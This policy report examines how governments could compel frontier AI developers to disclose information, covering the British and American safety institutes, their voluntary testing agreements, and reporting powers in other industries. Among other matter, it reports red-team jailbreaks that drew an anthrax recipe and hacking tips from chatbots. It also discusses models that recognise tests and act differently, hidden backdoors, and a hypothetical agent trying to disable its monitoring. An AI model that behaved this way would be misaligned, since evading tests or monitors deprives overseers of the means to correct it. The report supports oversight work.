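# Legal powers to obtain information from AI developers: what a government would need to monitor AI risk

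## What can a safety institute see today without legal powers?

An information power is any legal authority to make a company disclose, report, demonstrate or open something to a public body. Financial supervisors, medicines agencies and aviation authorities routinely use such powers. In AI they are newer and patchier, although developers know much more about their models than governments do. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier developers, know what went into a model, how it did in their own tests, how their staff use it before release and what has gone wrong with it. So far governments have mostly asked for this information, and a company can decline to give it unless a law obliges it to answer.

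A safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without powers to regulate. A regulator has legal authority over the companies in its field and can enforce rules, investigate suspected breaches and punish violations. An institute may understand a model better than any regulator would and still only be able to ask the developer to share it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and only legislation could give it one.

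### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The idea came out of a Downing Street meeting earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times account carried by The Indian Express. The companies were therefore involved from the start. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

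The American body is on its third name. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and agency names soon changed too, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the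 name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press used the same name in November, as does the official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The official page mentions no new authority accompanying the new name. It says CAISI will establish "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also charges CAISI, which tests American companies' models, with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

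### What the agreements cover

In outline, the developer in a voluntary agreement gives the institute a model before releasing it to the public. The institute's staff try to make the model do dangerous things, then tell the developer what they found.

A New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, test a chatbot that the paper agreed not to name. The testers asked in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax, and the chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team passes such results to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," the team's leader, Xander Davies, told the paper in an article that The Indian Express carried.

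That exercise tests whether a model's safeguards hold. A different test measures what the model could do if they failed. Safeguards interfere with this test because a refusal hides whether the model has the ability, and only the developer can easily remove them. Developers frequently do so for the American centre, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, which put the centre's total in May 2026 at more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never released to the public.

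OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the two older agreements continue under renegotiated memoranda, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The best guide to who takes part in Britain is the models AISI has tested, which include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, though such an agreement need not commit the company to submit every model.

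These arrangements are only weakly binding. According to The Next Web, companies can withdraw from the American agreements at any time, and the centre can neither subpoena documents nor delay a release. If so, a company that discovered a dangerous capability in its own model could lawfully decline to submit the model and release it anyway.

Even a developer that cooperates therefore keeps much of the control. It chooses whether an institute gets a model with or without its safeguards, and whether that model is an early version or nearly finished. Without legal powers, the institute cannot insist that the version it tests is the one that goes on sale. The developer also chooses how much access testers get. They may only be able to send queries and read the answers (black-box access), or they may also be able to inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour (white-box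 access). Whatever access AISI gets in a particular case, its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created, according to the New York Times, so they have to infer this from a more or less complete model.

Developers also choose when to share their models, though the US government has been trying to influence the timing. An executive order of June 2026 promised a voluntary process by which companies would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI executives said later that month that no such framework existed yet. In August, the administration settled the details of voluntary hacking tests but did not immediately tell the public how it would report the results or which metrics it would use, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety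 tests, White House official says*. The framework remained unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A developer's consent to testing doesn't guarantee that anyone beyond the testers will learn the results, because developers aren't the only ones with reasons to withhold them. AISI publishes some of its research but keeps a lot of it private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to do so when a finding shows a working route to a weapon. The American centre has stopped publishing its research altogether, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally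 to one of its offices. Some critics worry that officials there could alter or tone down findings, while other people expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

The agreements are entirely voluntary in law, but they may be less so in practice. When Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web interprets the testing agreements as partly an attempt by the other companies to show cooperation before they are forced to cooperate. A company under such pressure may well agree, but agreeing once does not oblige it to agree again.

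### What the access has produced

This loose arrangement has produced better results than one might expect. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the New York Times. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Davies's team also took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extract hacking tips.

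In 2026 the AI Security Institute also compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. If the shorter gap holds, a government that spots a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability, which no company could then switch off.

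This second finding may not have depended much on privileged access. Anyone could download the open models, and the closed models in the comparison were already on the market, so an outside laboratory with enough money could probably have attempted something similar, unless it needed the closed models' safeguards removed. The Mythos work is a clearer example of access that depends on a developer's consent, because nobody could have tested that model without Anthropic's permission.

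All of these results show how a model behaves when it is tested. AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and behave differently because of them. Where they do, test results are a weaker guide to behaviour in ordinary use. Pre-release tests also give an institute only indirect evidence of how a developer uses a model inside the company, before or without public release.

### Access in the autumn of 2026

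Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had given access to comparable American bodies, and this was the first time it had left the British institute out of pre-release testing.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The reason is much less clear. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Financial Times, citing unnamed British officials, reported signs of a wider protectionist turn among American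 technology companies. Any such turn cannot have been uniform, because de Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official, also unnamed, defended it: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had answered ITPro's request for confirmation when ITPro published its article, but the story fit earlier reporting. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC had cited two people familiar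 with the matter in August who said the administration was deciding who got early access to the two companies' models, while the White House called participation voluntary.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", which is Google's. He did not list the others, and The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model beyond the one from Anthropic.

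Officials have confirmed that AISI went without Mythos 5.1 and that it had the latest models to test by 12 October. Only unnamed sources have described the request made in between, the office it came from and its withdrawal. Narayan came close to confirming their account when he said Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access", which would have had little point if Washington had no say.

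Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, and the institute may have gone without particular models for longer or shorter than that. Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks when Narayan spoke, and he did not say whether AISI had received it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Anthropic shut the British out of Mythos 5.1 in September because of the White House request. That may be right, particularly if the policy applied to every new frontier model. But the first report of a request came more than three weeks after the release, and neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly linked the request to the exclusion.

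A developer left AISI out of a major release without breaking any legal duty to the institute, and the evidence for this does not depend on unnamed sources. If the unnamed sources are also right, a foreign government could get the institute excluded by asking two companies. Narayan acknowledged the problem, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

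### The case for relying on consent

The first advantage of voluntary access is speed. The American centre went from two participating developers to five without an act of Congress. AISI was testing Mythos while most governments still had no access to it, although the model came from a company in another country and AISI had no legal power to demand it.

Handing over a model with its safeguards removed exposes the worst of the product to a government. A developer may do this more readily for a research body that will help fix the faults than for an authority that could fine it. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies said of the companies. Testers also need the developer's staff, who know how to set up the access, switch off the filters and explain why the model behaves oddly. Willing help from these engineers is more useful to an institute than documents sent over by the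 legal department.

It is harder to say how far the record supports this. The six days for Mythos show that access can be quick when the developer wants it to be, but they are little evidence of whether compelled access would be slower, since AISI has never had any. Five months later, the same developer gave the institute nothing before releasing a successor to that model. The developer's candour is real, but the developer decides when to offer it, and an institute cannot reliably tell a company with nothing to hide from one that has kept back an awkward model. Sunak's reason for creating AISI was that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", and although they no longer do all the evaluation themselves, they still choose what to submit.

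Developers keep cooperating mostly because of reputation and politics. The Next Web argues that the American centre's leverage depends on a credible threat of legislation, and that the threat is weak under an administration that has said it prefers light regulation. AISI's access is even less secure, because it depends on American companies and, if the September reports are right, on the White House as well.

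## What does a government need to know to track AI risk?

A government needs more than the results of pre-release tests to track AI risk over time. It has to work out which information from developers would be useful before deciding which legal powers to take.

### What belongs on the list

Much of the current thinking goes back to Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), who in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed that developers report to governments, to each other and to independent experts. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry. It sorts the information into three groups:

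- **Development and deployment:** current and planned training runs, with their data, computing power and techniques, and the uses people make of the models.
- **Risks and harms:** safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.
- **Mitigations:** safeguards, security, staff screening and internal review, including occasions when a company's procedures failed or it did not follow them.

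Only governments would receive the development information, because competitors could exploit it. The rest would also go to independent experts and to developers that file reports of their own. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a capability. It also leaves open when a company should report, which could be a fixed number of days before release, for example, or whenever a model crosses some threshold of capability.

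The framework has no separate entry for a developer's use of its own models, but several papers from 2026 cover this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the risks of models misbehaving on their own initiative and of employees misusing or stealing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for developers, such as how long their models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how that affects human oversight.

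The table lists eight kinds of information. Seven come from these proposals, and the eighth is internal dissent, which none of the papers discusses at length. The deadlines are inferences from what a government could still do with each kind of information when it arrived.

| Information | Risk it bears on | Who holds it | When it must arrive | Could outsiders learn it without the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
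| Training compute and plans | Sudden jumps in capability | Research and finance teams; cloud suppliers hold part | Before a large training run starts | Roughly, from public sources; plans hardly ever |
| Capability test results and how testers got them | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Evaluation team; outside testers hold their own results | Before internal use, before release and after major updates | Partly, once the model is on sale |
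| Safeguards | Misuse by customers or staff | Safety and product teams | Before release and whenever they change | Partly, by attacking the public product |
| Internal deployment | Sabotage by a model, misuse by staff | Research and infrastructure teams | When a much more capable model enters use | Hardly at all |
| Use of AI in AI research | Progress that outruns oversight | Engineering logs, staff surveys, compute accounts | At short intervals, and at once after a jump | Only rough signs, such as staff numbers |
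| Security of model weights | Theft, then use without safeguards | Security team | Defences before the model is worth stealing; breaches within hours | No, unless a theft becomes public |
| Incidents and near misses | Any of the above, at an early stage | Monitoring and security teams; victims hold part | Within hours or days | Visible harm sometimes, near misses almost never |
| Internal safety decisions and dissent | Release despite known dangers | Managers, directors and individual staff | Before the decision takes effect | Only if staff speak out |

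Even when outsiders can measure what a model can do, they need to know the test conditions to interpret the result. For the hacking tests in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives each model a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its measure. A government that received the score without the budget could easily underestimate the model.

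Internal deployment is much harder to see from outside. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. During such a period, staff may work with versions that lack the usual refusals, and the models may have access to the code and computers the company uses to build their successors.

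Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside companies. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and it warns against reading much into lines of code. These figures are useful, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish, so a government would want to see the records behind them.

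Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect four measures from AI companies: how much staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, how the company divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget it spends on computing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that such measures lag behind events and that nobody has established what value would indicate too much automation. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some similar figures, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit its own use of AI.

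Governments have begun to treat AI risk as urgent. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, cited to a parliamentary committee a letter in which AISI wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He named four guardrails he wanted, including that developers be transparent with governments and the public (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

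A government needs to know how developers protect their models' weights, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But publishing a description of the defences would help a malicious employee get round them, so Delaney and colleagues recommend sending that description to regulators in a confidential annex.

Most near misses are known only to the developer. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. If an AI agent tries to disable its monitoring and fails, nobody is harmed, so the attempt would appear only in the developer's logs.

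Researchers have written least about internal decisions and dissent. Kolt and colleagues come closest to covering these when they ask companies to report failures to follow their own procedures. If a safety team objected to a release and a manager overruled the team, a government would learn from the record that people who knew the model well thought it unready, which no test result could show. But staff who expect officials to read their objections may stop writing them down.

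### What testing from outside can miss

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a grey-box level of access between black-box and white-box. Black-box testers may see the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, or get a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets testers examine and change the internals.

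The paper treats a tester's access to a model, information about it, and time to test it as separate matters. A tester might have deep access but know nothing about the training data, or know a great deal but have only three days. The paper suggests that black-box access with a little information may be enough for a minor update. It reserves white-box access with full information mainly for models that make a step change in capability, or for release decisions that depend on the test result.

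Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, yet AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But during a longer evaluation the developer may keep changing the model, so the results may apply to a version that is never released.

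Black-box testing misses some dangers because nobody can try every possible question. A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and testers who never try that input will not find it. A model can also have an ability that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal but a little further training does, so grey-box access gives a better idea of the worst a model could do.

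Filling other gaps requires documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for training records, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Training records can show how much material on dangerous biology got past the filters, and so where testers should look. Logs can show what a model did in use, with which permissions, and whether anyone noticed. The developer's defences also need inspection, and some cannot be tested through the public product alone. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe how a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

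*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, because queries produce concrete evidence about the actual system, are easy to repeat, and give results that are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Queries do produce evidence about the actual system, which is a good reason not to accept documents in place of access to the model. A training record may be accurate and still describe a different version from the one on sale. But the guarantee holds only if a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and there is now good reason to doubt that.

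*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), two of whose co-authors work at AISI, measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers showed 12 models 746 records of AI interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live product, and scored how well each model's answers separated the two groups. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real exchange, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the closed models, the newest from each company scored highest.

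An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with software tools. The two studies used different records and questions, so comparing their scores directly is risky.

These numbers measure how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper bound, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. The researchers did not measure whether models act on what they recognise, and they had to assume the models answered honestly. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic any one company sees.

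Work on models' internals suggests that their ability to recognise tests matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Other researchers, cited by Li and colleagues, altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. Such experiments require access to a model's internals, which a chat window does not provide. An outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intends) because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

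Training records can help here as well. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A tester who received only the final version would see the 80% but not the rise, and would have less chance of finding out what caused it. Logs of ordinary work avoid the problem because they record what a model did when there was no test to recognise. They also contain customers' data and company secrets, so a government would need secure ways to read them.

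### How old the information can be

If a developer must report every three months and has one month to prepare each report, the government's newest information can be up to four months old. The report covering January to March arrives at the end of April, when its newest information is a month old. By the time the next report arrives at the end of July, that information is four months old.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. For software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Anthropic also puts the doubling at "roughly every four months", but it cites METR's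 measurements too, so the agreement is probably weaker confirmation than it looks.

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every *T* months, then information that is *d* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). For four-month-old information, the factor is 2 if the doubling time is four months, and about 1.8 if it is 4.7 months, which is AISI's figure. So a government whose latest report describes a model that can handle one-hour tasks may be dealing with a model that can handle tasks of nearly two hours.

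The measure has serious limits. Only six tasks in AISI's set take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completes all six every time, so the set can barely measure the newest models. Human experts timed just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. The trend is based on few models, although leaving out any one of them only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend.

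More importantly, a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. AISI's tests do not show how well a model would do against a real network with people defending it. The trend also describes the leading models as a group, so a particular developer may have changed nothing in four months or made a much larger jump than the average. Still, the calculation shows that a quarterly report can be badly out of date.

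Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February. On the same timetable, a report on that use would have reached the government at the end of April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced the model publicly. A shorter reporting interval would help, and so would a duty to report after particular events. Delaney and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Without the 90-day limit, the timing of reports would depend on which updates the developer counted as major.

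### Checking a rule and finding a new risk

An official checking compliance starts from a rule and asks for the facts that would show a breach. For example, President Biden's executive order on AI initially required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. To tell whether a model was covered, an official needed only the number of operations used to train it and a way to check that number.

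Risks that no rule covers yet are harder to find, because nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model. It was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before. Under a rule that required tests only for new models, AISI might have missed this, and a compliance check would have found nothing wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists fixed compliance criteria of this kind as one of three recurring gaps in how regulations treat internal deployment, along with unclear scope and developers' advantage in information.

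The same distinction helps answer the complaint that nobody has set thresholds for AI's role in AI research. A regulator needs a threshold to enforce, but an institute can learn from trends without one, particularly when it sees two together. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase. Neither change necessarily breaks a rule, but together they would give a government good reason to ask the company about them. The government would need regular figures, preferably from several companies, to notice such changes, and it would need to be able to ask follow-up questions without first suspecting an offence.

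Kolt and colleagues argue that this kind of visibility has to come first, since policymakers who cannot see how developers build and use a technology cannot decide what rules about it should achieve. That seems right, but a company can't easily tell when it has fully answered an open-ended question, and a government may collect far more than its staff can read. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The deterrent is likely to be strongest where a company expects punishment for what it reports, and it especially affects near misses, because often only the company knows that they happened.

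## How do regulators in other industries get information and check it?

Regulators of banks, aircraft and nuclear plants have for decades used some legal powers to obtain information that companies may not want to disclose, and others to check it. A regulator usually needs both, because a company that is required to answer can still give an inaccurate or incomplete answer.

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* contains most of these instruments. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it against social media, search and pornography services. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives similar powers to two financial regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The American examples come from the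 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and from the regulators of banking, aviation and nuclear power. The table gives the main terms of each instrument ("CFR" is the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains American agencies' rules).

| Instrument | Trigger | Who can be addressed | Deadline | Penalty | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
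| Information notice (Online Safety Act, section 100) | Ofcom needs the information for its online safety work | Service providers, and anyone else who appears to have it | Set in the notice; at least 7 days for live viewing | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; up to 2 years in prison for knowing or reckless falsehood | Facts nobody thought to ask about |
| Information notice (Financial Services and Markets Act, section 165) | The regulator reasonably needs it for its functions | Authorised firms and people connected with them | A reasonable period, or "without delay" to an authorised officer | A court can treat refusal as contempt; up to 2 years in prison for knowing or reckless falsehood | Problems the firm has not noticed |
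| Special report (FTC Act, section 6(b)) | The FTC decides to ask | Most businesses, but not banks | A reasonable period | Daily fines after 30 days in default; up to 3 years in prison for wilful falsehood | Anything that happens after the company answers |
| Periodic report (US Code, title 12, section 1817) | The end of each quarter | Every insured bank | Usually 30 days | Up to $1 million or 1% of assets a day, whichever is less, for knowing or reckless falsehood, before inflation adjustments | Anything the form leaves out |
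| Event report (10 CFR 50.72) | A listed event at a reactor | The plant's operator | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Fines or action against the licence | Events the operator misses |
| Confidential incident report (US Aviation Safety Reporting System) | Someone makes or sees a safety mistake | Nobody has to report; pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew may | 10 days, to qualify for protection | None | How common a problem is |
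| Skilled-person report (Financial Services and Markets Act, section 166) | Any matter on which the regulator could use section 165 | Authorised firms and people connected with them | Set by the regulator | As for section 165 | Anything outside the scope the regulator sets |
| Interview (Online Safety Act, section 106) | An open investigation | Past and present officers, partners and employees | Usually at least 7 days | A fine | What the person does not know |
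| Entry and inspection (Online Safety Act, Schedule 12) | Ofcom needs it for its functions | Occupiers of UK business premises that the service uses | At least 7 days' notice without a warrant | Obstruction is a crime | Material that the British premises cannot reach |
| Resident inspector (10 CFR 50.70) | The plant has a licence | The plant's operator | Immediate access | Fines or action against the licence | Faults where inspectors do not look |

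### Information notices

An information notice is a formal demand for specified documents or answers by a deadline. Under section 100, Ofcom can demand any information it needs to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to use them. It doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking a rule, and research is one of the purposes the section lists. A safety institute would want the same freedom to study risks that no rule covers yet. Ofcom must explain why it wants the information, and the demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use it. The company can withhold legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers.

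Ofcom can also demand information that doesn't exist yet, by requiring a company to "obtain or generate" it. Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* interprets this as a power to require companies to run tests. Ofcom might send a company a set of illegal material and require it to report how much its detection software catches. The first two subsections of section 100 don't mention tests, and Ofcom infers the power from a reference to them in the third. An AI statute could prevent disputes over this power by explicitly mentioning tests.

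The third subsection also lets Ofcom require a company to demonstrate a system operating in real time. Ofcom would normally send a draft notice, settle the details of the demonstration with the company and then give it at least seven days to prepare. The company's staff would run the system while an authorised official watched, probably by screen sharing on a video call. The official could not operate or alter the system. Afterwards, the company would usually send the results in writing.

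Ofcom can use live viewing even when a company has no premises in Britain, whereas an audit or an inspection without a warrant lets it watch only on equipment at British premises. This would suit a government whose main AI developers are abroad. British officials could, for example, watch an American developer test a model on the developer's own servers. But they would have little way of knowing whether the staff were running the newest version or had given it enough computing power to show what it could do. Ofcom also doesn't expect to demand open-ended tests, whereas AISI's red team finds weaknesses by trying whatever it likes. Live viewing is therefore a good way to check a developer's account of its own tests, but a poor replacement for direct access to the model.

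Financial regulators can sometimes get information faster. Section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* normally gives a firm a reasonable period to answer, but an official with written authorisation can require an answer "without delay". That helps when a regulator fears that a firm would use the time to alter its records. The power also covers people connected with the firm, such as other companies in its group. To protect financial stability, section 165A also lets the Prudential Regulation Authority require information from some outsiders, including companies that provide services to regulated firms. A similar provision for AI could cover the cloud companies that rent out computing power, whose records would help officials check what a developer told them about how much training it was doing.

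Notices work well for routine material. In 2025 Ofcom requested 104 records of risk assessments, in which services set out the dangers to their users, and received all of them. The records were often poor. *Lessons in online safety*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that 69 of the 104 didn't name the person responsible for the assessment, and that many providers failed to identify the risks of their own features, such as encrypted messaging. Because it had the records, Ofcom could see these problems and press for something better.

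The penalties for not answering have been modest so far. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites, £100,000 for sending information after the deadline, on top of £500,000 for having no age checks. Ofcom also imposed a fixed penalty of £20,000 on 4chan for failing to comply with two notices, and a daily penalty that reached its maximum of £6,000 after 60 days (Ofcom, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*). If penalties totalling £26,000 don't persuade an internet forum to answer, they are unlikely to persuade a frontier developer. The statutory maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue would, but only if the developer believed that the regulator would impose it and could collect it.

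A notice is also useless if the company has already deleted the information. A later update to Ofcom's *Statement* (2024) explains that, since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had to order relevant services to preserve information when a coroner sends it certain details about a child's death. A power to order an AI developer to preserve its logs after an incident would impose little burden, and officials could use it before they knew what to ask.

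### Special reports to study an industry

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business, on oath if it wishes. The FTC does not need to suspect a breach of the law. It often sends similar orders to several companies at once, which lets it study a whole industry. The section covers most businesses, including AI developers.

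This instrument can be slow. In December 2020 the FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies about how they collected and used personal data. The companies had 45 days to answer, but the FTC's staff did not publish their report until September 2024. Most of the delay presumably came after the answers arrived, so more analysts might have shortened it. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete would double about nine times in a period that long.

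Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an American agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. AI has an advantage here because there are few enough American frontier developers for an agency to question them all without reaching that threshold.

### Reports that arrive without a request

Officials need some idea of what to ask before they can send a useful notice. Standing reporting duties, which require companies to report at fixed times or after specified events, partly solve this problem. Every insured American bank files a report on its finances each quarter, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. A bank officer declares that the report is correct, and directors attest to it. All the banks use standard forms and accounting rules, so supervisors can compare them and spot unusual changes at any one bank.

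Nuclear operators must also notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various less serious events. For many of these events, they must also send a written report within 60 days. The early notice gives officials a chance to respond, and the written report lets the operator explain the cause once its engineers have found it. Reporting for AI incidents could need the same two stages, since a developer may know that a model has escaped its restrictions days before finding out how it happened.

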